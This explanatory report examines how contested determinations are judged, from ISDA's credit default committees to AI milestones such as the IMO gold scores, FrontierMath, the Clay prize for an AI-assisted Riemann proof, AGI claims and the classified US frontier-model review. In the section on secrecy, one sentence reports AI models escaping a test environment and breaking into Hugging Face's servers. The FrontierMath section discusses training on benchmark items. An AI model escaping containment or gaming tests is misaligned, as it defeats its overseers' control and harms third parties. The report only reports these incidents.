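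A question goes to external reviewers, who have no stake in the answer, only when the committee splits. If at least 80% of the members agree, there is no review and the losing side cannot appeal, even if the answer serves the members' own interests. The committee can reopen a question if new information appears, but that is little help to someone who thinks the members misread the information they already had.

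The rules allow firms to vote to protect their own trades without outsiders being able to tell, and that possibility has been enough for the criticism to continue. None of this proves that firms have done so.

### The review of 2024 and what followed

In December 2023 ISDA appointed the law firm Linklaters to carry out an independent review. ISDA (2024) published the report the following May and opened a public consultation. According to its own summary, Linklaters found that the market needed a process of this kind and that the existing one had been "effective overall". It also recommended improvements.

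That finding deserves some weight, but most of the people consulted worked inside the system. Kramer Levin's *ISDA Opens Consultation on Credit Derivatives DC Review* lists the main contributors as nine committee members, two clearing houses, two companies that supply the market with data and services, the secretary's lawyers, five regulators and a law firm representing investors. Investors outside the committees had the most reason to complain, and Risk.net's *CDS review seeks to tackle conflicts ‘elephant’* reports that some of them considered the process opaque.

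BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024) reported broad support for a separate governance body, more openness about decisions and up to three independent members on the committees. Regulators apparently wanted to go further. In IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025), Simon Firth, the Linklaters partner who led the review, said regulators hoped to make the committees "completely independent" and called the conflicts of interest "significant".

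The Governance Committee came first. ISDA published its charter in July 2025, and the determinations committees gave up the power to write their own rules. The new committee doesn't decide cases. Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee* describes it as separate from and independent of the determinations committees, but eight of the 11 firms that vote on defaults also had a representative among its 18 members in July 2026. Unlike the determinations committees, it publishes minutes of its meetings and the names of the individuals who represent the firms.

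Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would have committees try to publish the main factors behind their decisions, especially on new issues. The statement would not attribute opinions to particular firms, and it would include dissenting views only if the voting members unanimously agreed. A committee could skip the explanation when the reason was obvious or when it was following a decision it had already explained. The draft would also make committees accept many questions automatically, which would stop members from keeping inconvenient ones off the agenda.

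These proposals were open for comment until 30 May 2026, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees. The list of adopted changes has no entry after July 2025, so the proposals may not be in force yet.

In February 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) discussed complaints that decisions came out at unpredictable times. Members suggested releasing them at least an hour after the market closes, so that everyone could read them before trading resumed. They also wanted to avoid holding a decision back for another day just because its explanation was unfinished, since the explanation can follow later if the market is waiting for the decision.

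The hardest unsolved problem is what evidence the committees can use. They have to base their votes on information that is public or that they can publish, but more companies now borrow privately, under contracts that outsiders cannot read. In July 2026 the Governance Committee asked for a draft rule that would let committees or their lawyers see confidential documents about debts. This should improve decisions, but members had already worried in February that firms without a committee seat would know less than firms with one. The April minutes record discussion of limiting this risk by accepting only documents about the debt itself and perhaps letting only the committee's lawyers read them.

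After a call for bids in November 2025, ISDA and the Governance Committee chose S&P Global Market Intelligence as the committees' new administrator and secretary. The consultation supported adding independent members, but every voter on the 2026 list is a bank or an investment firm. The reforms have therefore changed who writes the rules and who runs the process, but not who decides whether a borrower has defaulted.

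### Dating recessions without a deadline

The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private US organisation, has a committee that decides when recessions began and ended. It names its members, who are economists, and publishes its criteria, which define a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee also lists the statistics it considers, such as employment and personal income. It deliberates in private and explains its conclusions, but does not publish individual members' votes.

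The committee also waits for good data. It announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier, and in July 2021 that one had ended in April 2020. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall in economic activity was so deep and widespread. An outsider who had read the criteria could not have been sure beforehand that the committee would count it.

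People can tolerate this much judgement and delay partly because the committee's dates are mainly a historical record. But swap sellers who owe money and buyers who need it can't wait a year for better statistics.

### What a contract about AI could borrow

Much of the default committees' procedure would work for a contract that depends on an AI milestone. The parties could publish in advance the criteria and how the panel will be chosen, give the panel a deadline, and announce its decision when markets are closed. If the panel split, three outsiders could choose between two written arguments and publish their reasons. None of this would require the developer to reveal how its model works.

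The contract could also separate the date of the decision from the date of the milestone. The default committees decide both whether a credit event occurred and when. An AI panel could likewise spend several months examining a model and then find that the model had met the test in March. The companies would then refund any payments made since that date. This would give both sides less to gain from delay.

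An expert panel on AI could avoid these conflicts of interest. Default committees use traders because traders know the market and the same firms are available for every case. Two companies with a contract about AI can exclude anyone with a financial interest when they first set up the panel, although they may struggle to recruit experts without one. They could also require panel members to publish their holdings, which the default committees have never done.

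A swap trader also has some incentive to be fair that a member of a one-off AI panel would lack. A bank that stretches a definition to avoid a payout today may need the same definition to collect one next year, and its competitors will remember how it voted. An AGI panel might decide only one case, with no earlier decisions to follow and no later ones in which its interpretation could affect its members.

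The definition of default is the hardest part to copy. Under the standard terms, a failure to pay means that the borrower has missed payments totaling at least $1 million after any grace period has ended. The committee can check the amount, the due date and whether the money arrived. Greece's restructuring was more complicated, but the committee still had to answer a specific question, namely whether the new terms had become binding on every holder.

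"AGI" has no comparable definition. A panel could follow the default committees' procedure perfectly, publish every vote and still be choosing the definition while applying it. The companies could avoid this by naming a narrower milestone, such as a set of tasks that a model must complete without help. They would then know what the panel was deciding, but a model might pass the test without being able to do the work they cared about.

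## Who judges AI records in mathematics, benchmarks and public bets

Even for a narrow milestone, someone has to judge whether a model has reached it. The judges of some of the best-known claims about AI have ranged from contest officials to the company that built the model.

| Claim | Judges | Who chose them | Were the criteria fixed in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's gold score at the 2025 mathematics Olympiad | The contest's coordinators | The contest | Yes, the same ones as for students |
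| OpenAI's gold score at the same contest | Three former medallists | OpenAI | Partly; the graders lacked the official marking guidelines |
| OpenAI's 2024 record on the FrontierMath benchmark | OpenAI | Nobody else had a say | Yes, each problem had a set answer |
| A computer passing the Turing test by 2029 | Three interviewers | A committee set up under the rules of a bet | Yes, since 2002 |
| The Riemann proof's right to a $1 million prize | The Clay Mathematics Institute, with expert advisers | The institute | Partly; the institute interprets them |
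| The arrival of AGI in September 2026 | Two technology executives | Nobody | No |

### Two gold scores in one contest

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was the minimum for a gold medal that year, so either model would have fallen to silver if a grader had deducted one more point.

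Google submitted its answers to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) coordinators who mark the students' work. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. OpenAI had not officially entered (Newswav, *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold*). Former contestants graded its answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Google AI system wins gold medal in prestigious math competition* (2025). OpenAI said that three former medallists marked each proof separately and then agreed on every score.

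Thang Luong, who led Google's work on the contest, objected that OpenAI's graders had not followed the IMO's official guidelines, as TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reported. Those guidelines set out how many points to give for an incomplete argument, and people outside the contest didn't have them. A former medallist has a good idea of how coordinators mark, but that may not be enough when the score is exactly on the boundary. OpenAI had also picked the graders itself.

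Luong worked for OpenAI's rival and was hardly neutral. OpenAI, like Google, posted its model's proofs online, so any mathematician who doubted the score of 35 could check them for a reason to deduct a point. Publishing the work is a good remedy when judges have an interest in the result, but it works unusually well in mathematics, because a written proof contains nearly all the evidence a grader needs.

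The proofs don't show how the models produced them. Luong and Lockhart acknowledged that the IMO reviewed the answers, not Google's system or process. So the coordinators did not confirm that Google's model had kept to the time limit, and nobody independent confirmed the claim by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei that the company's model had worked without tools or internet access. These conditions matter a lot. In 2024 Google's systems scored 28 points, enough for silver, but only after experts had translated the problems into a formal language and the systems had computed for two to three days. Google chose to disclose that it gave its 2025 model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on Olympiad questions.

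The companies also argued about timing. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, two days before Google. According to Analytics India Magazine, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the one organiser he had spoken to had asked only that OpenAI wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did.

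Whoever was right, the company that used its own graders got press coverage first. The IMO could ask the company to wait, but could not force it to, because the company had not entered the contest. A contest that wants AI developers to use its graders may need to offer them something in return, such as a certificate that journalists insist on seeing.

### The benchmark that OpenAI had paid for

Olympiad problems are new each year, so a developer can't train a model on the answers beforehand. A benchmark reuses its problems for months or years, and its results mean little if one developer has already studied the problems.

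FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, made by the research group Epoch AI and announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while other companies' models and OpenAI's own earlier ones scored less than 2%. The public learned on the day of the o3 announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark (Fortune, 2025).

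The rest became public in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI wrote in a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

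That may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it at the time, because OpenAI had run the test itself and the 50 reserved problems were not ready. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the reserved set, as The Decoder also reported.

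When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The public version was a different model from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. Percentages like these are hard to interpret without a description of the test conditions.

Both organisations were responsible for the secrecy about OpenAI's funding. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch AI asked before launching the benchmark but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically. Some of them might have refused to write problems for a company whose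 models would be tested on them.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. The reserved set of 50 problems also helps, but only partly, because OpenAI owns those problems and can read them, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the scores, but it cannot show OpenAI's problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

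### Why test items can stay secret when criteria are public

None of the information Epoch AI published in January 2025 would have helped a model solve a problem. The maker of a benchmark can name its authors, its sponsors and everyone with access, and explain how it marks answers and how many attempts a model gets, while keeping the live problems secret. For a while FrontierMath did the opposite, in that one developer could see most of the problems but the public didn't know who had paid for them.

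Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that openness about procedures makes a benchmark more valid while openness about individual items makes it less so. In their model, the power of an item to tell the best AI systems apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best systems. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, and it falls if the item is much too easy or much too hard. The last quantity, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, either because it has leaked or because developers have trained for problems like it.

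Suppose that φ is 1 for a problem at exactly the right difficulty. The problem contributes 1 to the benchmark if it is secret and z is 0, but only 0.1 if it leaks and z rises to 0.9. Publishing the sponsor's name does not change z. Publishing the criteria might raise z slightly, because a developer who knows the format and scoring rule can prepare for them. But students do this for every public exam, and examiners cope by writing new questions.

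The model also gives a reason to end the secrecy eventually. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. For these problems φ is now close to zero. If it is 0.02, keeping a problem secret preserves a contribution of 0.02 and leaking it would leave 0.002, so there is almost nothing left to protect. (The problems could still be useful for comparing weaker models, which might justify waiting a little longer.)

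Once a test has reached this point, its maker can publish the old problems so that outsiders can look for wrong answers and judge how hard the problems really were. If a developer owns the problems, publishing them would require the developer's consent. A contract for a new benchmark could settle this in advance by setting a publication date or a score that triggers release.

This argument protects only the items, a limit that also matters for the classified benchmarks that the US government uses on frontier models.

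### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell a machine from a person. The winner's chosen charity gets the money.

Under the rules Kapor and Kurzweil published for their bet, three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the volunteers.

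The bet avoids the trade-off over secret test items because the judges make up their questions during the interviews, so there is nothing to leak. But the choice of judges becomes more important. Someone who has spent years studying how language models write will catch a machine that would fool most people, and under the rules a committee picks the judges by its own best judgement. A reader of the rules could therefore know the pass mark decades ahead and still not know whether a given model would pass.

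### The Clay prize and the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude model, according to 부산일보's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

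A mathematician can confirm that the theorem is true without reading all 17 million lines, by checking that the final statement and its definitions express the Riemann hypothesis correctly and that Lean accepts the code. These checks largely replace the search for errors that the Clay Institute's two-year waiting period seems designed to allow.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not shortened the wait, which under its 2018 rules starts only when a qualifying outlet publishes the proof. Alpöge released the proof as computer code, so each month a journal takes to referee it will push the earliest possible prize further beyond November 2028. The outlet normally needs named editors and a public refereeing process in which suitable experts verify the paper. The institute can relax these conditions if its chosen experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, which might help with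 a proof that no referee could read in full.

If mathematicians then generally accept the proof, the institute decides whether it deserves detailed study. If so, it must appoint a special committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The rules do not require the institute to name the members. It did name them when it awarded its only Millennium Prize so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010, so it can evidently do this without deterring good mathematicians from serving.

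What counts as general acceptance is less clear. On 4 December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic, but it also referred to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" and expected the path there to be arduous. The 2018 rules refer to rigorous examination and general acceptance by mathematicians, but do not use the word "understanding". Until recently, few people had reason to separate examination and acceptance from understanding, because mathematicians mostly came to accept a long proof by working through it.

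Lean can now give mathematicians confidence that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, told the BBC that it was a little disappointing that no human fully understands the proof, as 부산일보 reported. If acceptance means confidence that the theorem is true, the proof could qualify quickly. If it means that experts can explain why the theorem is true, the prize may have to wait for years of further work. The Clay Mathematics Institute has indicated that it prefers the second reading. It deserves credit for saying so publicly well before it has to decide, especially as its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* warns that it will give no guidance beyond the rules. But it has not said how many people must understand the proof, or how well.

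The institute also has to decide who would get the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it was still discussing this and that the rules predated AI. The rules allow a prize for one person or for several "solvers" or their heirs, but don't specify whether someone who directs an AI system counts as a solver. They also let the institute share the prize with people whose earlier published ideas were crucial. They have no similar provision for mathematicians who make a proof understandable afterwards, even though the prize may now depend on their work.

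A dispute over credit for work on another Millennium Problem exposed a further gap. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed directions from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied it. It later credited both men for concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

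Anyone can run OpenAI's Lean proof, but doing so doesn't show where the ideas came from. The Clay rule on earlier ideas mentions only published ones, so it may not cover Buckmaster's complaint. The institute may withhold a prize altogether if it cannot settle who deserves the credit. OpenAI has said that it will not claim the money, according to eNCA (2026), but that doesn't resolve the dispute over credit. Since the institute doesn't have to explain its decisions, the public might never learn how it weighed the competing claims.

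These gaps would cause less trouble if the institute published its reasons. Mathematicians could learn from a short statement on acceptance and credit how the institute will treat the next AI-assisted proof, and the statement need not reveal what any adviser said in private.

### "AGI has arrived"

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both men lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold for the evidence.

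Huang and Brockman were free to give their opinions about AGI, and unlike the panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, neither had been appointed to make a finding. But without a test, no result could have shown either of them to be wrong.

The AGI Society, which has its own journal and conference, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, starting with Alan Turing's. This is a reasonable way to judge a claim that came without criteria, because the tests were older than the model and could not have been designed to fit it. The society chose which tests to include after hearing the claim, but it included a wide range and did not announce its own verdict.

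The results were uneven. Besides the 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some of the older tests, including Turing's, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other proposed tests had no direct results for Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, measured the same model at 62.7% with its standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Someone who had promised to recognise AGI at 90% would have needed to say beforehand which setup counted. ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

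The critic Gary Marcus answered Huang with criteria that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had published for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They had listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Some are easier to judge than others. A computer can check whether a model has turned a written proof into formal code, but people will disagree about whether it has written a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, so a panel of judges will decide that.

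The society also asked which system was being judged, and whether a company may combine the achievements of several. Any future panel would need answers to both questions before deciding whether a company has built AGI. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result within days of the two statements, and many readers would have counted it in Astra's favour. But according to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

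## The classified US test for frontier models

The US government has a classified test for the AI models that worry it most. President Donald Trump ordered officials to create it through Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. By November, the government was also refusing to release the seven-page framework for companies that submit their models.

### The text of the order

Trump gave the job to the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency. The three departments had to consult the president's science adviser, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Cyber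 Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House.

Within 60 days these officials had to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the others, according to the Federal Register. The natural reading is that the director decides both where the threshold is and which models have crossed it, though the phrase could refer to the threshold alone. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything.

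The public knows that the director, General Joshua Rudd, is responsible for the tests, whereas it didn't know who was responsible for OpenAI's AGI panel. But the people who run the tests can stay anonymous, as the government's reviewers of risky virus research did. The US law that opens many advisory committees' meetings to the public also doesn't apply to a group made up entirely of federal officials.

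The officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model before the public does so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Trump also suggested in the order that covered models could help defend rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

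The 30 days end when the partners get the model, not when the public does. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the partners receive it on 31 March, the public could still be waiting in June without anyone having broken the limit.

Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. So a developer doesn't have to take part, but if it does and disagrees with the result, it can't use the order to sue.

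A House Republican summary said the order was meant to give the government an "early look" at powerful models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to participate, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks.

The reasoning in *Bennett v. Spear* suggests judging how voluntary the scheme really is by what happens to a company that refuses. Within ten days of signing the order, the government had given developers reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

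### From June to August

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of NIST that tests frontier models. Officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House in protest later that month. He welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He said its reports help other researchers and had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

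CAISI's publications had not made the testing of American models very transparent. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The instruction may therefore have deprived the public of more information about Chinese models than about American ones.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended access worldwide to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. The government first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again,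 without naming them or explaining how it chose them. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

That month, OpenAI initially offered its own next release, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted. It did so at the government's request, without any public order. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) wrote that the restriction lasted two weeks and that roughly 100 organisations were approved. De Mooy thought developers had probably concluded that "resisting costs more than complying".

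The directive to Anthropic came from a different agency under a different power, before the framework existed, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish a company for refusing a review. But any developer deciding whether to volunteer in August knew that the government had recently made a competitor withdraw its best models in an hour and a half. Outsiders can't apply the other half of the *Bennett* test, how often anyone has refused, because the government hasn't published who took part or what the results were.

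The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was ready but declined to describe it, saying the White House was not going to "broadcast" things to the whole world just because they were unclassified. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through the framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that were not invited learned nothing.

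Some of the contents leaked the same day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited people briefed on the meetings, who said that a covered model was a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework reportedly did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It excluded open models, which outsiders can download and run themselves. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit its own employees' use of it.

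If the leak is accurate, the secret criteria differ from the public ones. Trump's order concerns cyber capabilities, whereas "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The order also has no exception for open models. A developer that had read only the order could therefore wrongly conclude either that its model was covered or that it was exempt.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask for the text of the framework, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It sent the requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had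 launched in July under another part of the order.

The group asked only for what Protect Democracy called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not for the classified benchmarks or the threshold.

Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to hurry. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to set a deadline of 30 September. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), new models were already going through the review, so the documents would lose much of their value if they arrived after several more launches.

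Twenty-eight organisations signed a letter to Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. The signatories came from both left and right (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but not its standards, requirements and structure.

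The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement that month. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms that the government had given AI companies for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for both programmes

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

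### What the government withheld

An agency that withholds records in a case like this must justify withholding each one in a list called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reviews the index for this case, which covers three kinds of record.

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
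| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even without the records' contents, the index shows that the government sent the first of the messages about trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework, so it was choosing who got early access before it had finished the rules for that choice. The only record the government identified on its legal authority was a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. That may mean nobody wrote a separate legal opinion on the finished framework, though the search could have missed one. The index doesn't list any terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

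**Exemption 1** covers properly classified information. According to the government's letter, unauthorised disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". But the official who defended the secrecy in August had talked about "unclassified" things, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Trump's order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not use the word for the framework.

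The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. The general rules on classification allow this even after someone has requested a document, provided that a senior official is involved. It is also possible that only some passages are classified, although the government should then normally have released the rest, and it said that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. Sharing the framework with companies doesn't settle whether it is classified, since some of their employees may have security clearances.

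**Exemption 3** covers information that another law protects. In many national security cases it adds little to Exemption 1. For example, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence withheld records, a court found that both exemptions depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

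In the AI case, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 instead. Congress passed that law to encourage companies to tell the government about cyber threats without fearing lawsuits or publicity. The law seems more likely to protect something a company submitted than a framework that government officials wrote. But Trump told officials to design the framework "with AI developers", so the text could contain information that companies supplied.

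**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government got from someone else, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the law. The government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted. A company could reasonably object to competitors seeing its list. The customers' names are the companies' commercial information, but the government's decision to approve some of those customers is not. The government could publish how many customers it approved and rejected in each industry without naming any of them.

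**Exemption 5** covers internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government invokes the privileges for officials' discussions before a decision, lawyers' advice and communications with the president. The exemption fits the draft executive order well, because officials need to discuss a draft's legal problems candidly. But the privilege for discussions before a decision is a poor fit for the finished framework, which agencies had presented to companies as the rules.

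The presidential privilege could reach further. Fourteen agencies had earlier claimed it for plans they wrote under an executive order on voter registration, according to a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion* on a request by America First Legal Foundation. However, the agencies wrote those plans for the White House to consider, while the AI framework was also for companies to follow.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. A judge can read the seven disputed pages in private before deciding, which would at least let someone outside the administration compare them with the reasons for withholding them.

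### The case for secrecy

The exemptions describe what the government may withhold, but they don't settle whether it should. The administration has made its case for withholding information mostly in the October letter. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the White House has defended some secrecy about the evaluation as legitimate. Fortune noted that in August it was still unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside researchers' input.

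The argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is strong. A developer could train a model to do well or badly on a leaked test, as it could with FrontierMath's problems. A hostile government could also learn from the tests which kinds of attack American agencies worry about and perhaps which ones they can't yet stop.

The names of the trusted partners are also sensitive because each partner has early access to a model that may be unusually good at breaking into computers. A public list would show spies and criminals which hundred or so organisations to attack to gain access themselves. Some partners might also run important systems with known weaknesses that they had not yet fixed.

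Confidentiality may also persuade companies to take part. They hand over unreleased models and lists of customers voluntarily, and could stop if they expected that information to become public. The Congressional Research Service also warned that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems makes those systems an attractive target. The government therefore has reason to protect the evidence it receives, even from officials who don't need it.

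But none of these arguments applies to the time limit for a review or to how a developer can appeal. It is hard to imagine how an adversary would benefit from knowing that a company has 14 days to object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune.

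The secrecy also makes it harder for others to work on the same risks. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August, and two independent research groups published their own analysis the same day. As Protect Democracy complained, researchers outside the government couldn't know whether the government's review tested for this kind of behaviour, so they couldn't tell whether they were duplicating its work or filling a gap. TNW argued that incidents like this made it harder to defend a private review process.

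### Public thresholds in export controls

The US government has long published rules about technologies whose details it wanted to protect. Export controls on encryption were based on the length of the secret key in bits, and controls on computer hardware use measures such as processing speed. Exporters could look up whether a product needed a licence. De Mooy pointed out that the government's methods for assessing the technology stayed classified.

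De Mooy suggests the same division for AI. Officials could keep the attacks they use in testing secret but publish a simple measure so that developers know whether to expect a review. The obvious candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). An earlier US threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used the same number. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵. A company planning to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore know before training that it was above the European threshold and below the American one.

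Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A developer could stop training just below the threshold, use a more efficient method to get the same abilities from less computation, or make the model much better at hacking through further training that adds little computation. De Mooy would therefore use computation only to decide which models deserve a closer look, along with tests of dangerous capabilities and a check for important changes after the main training.

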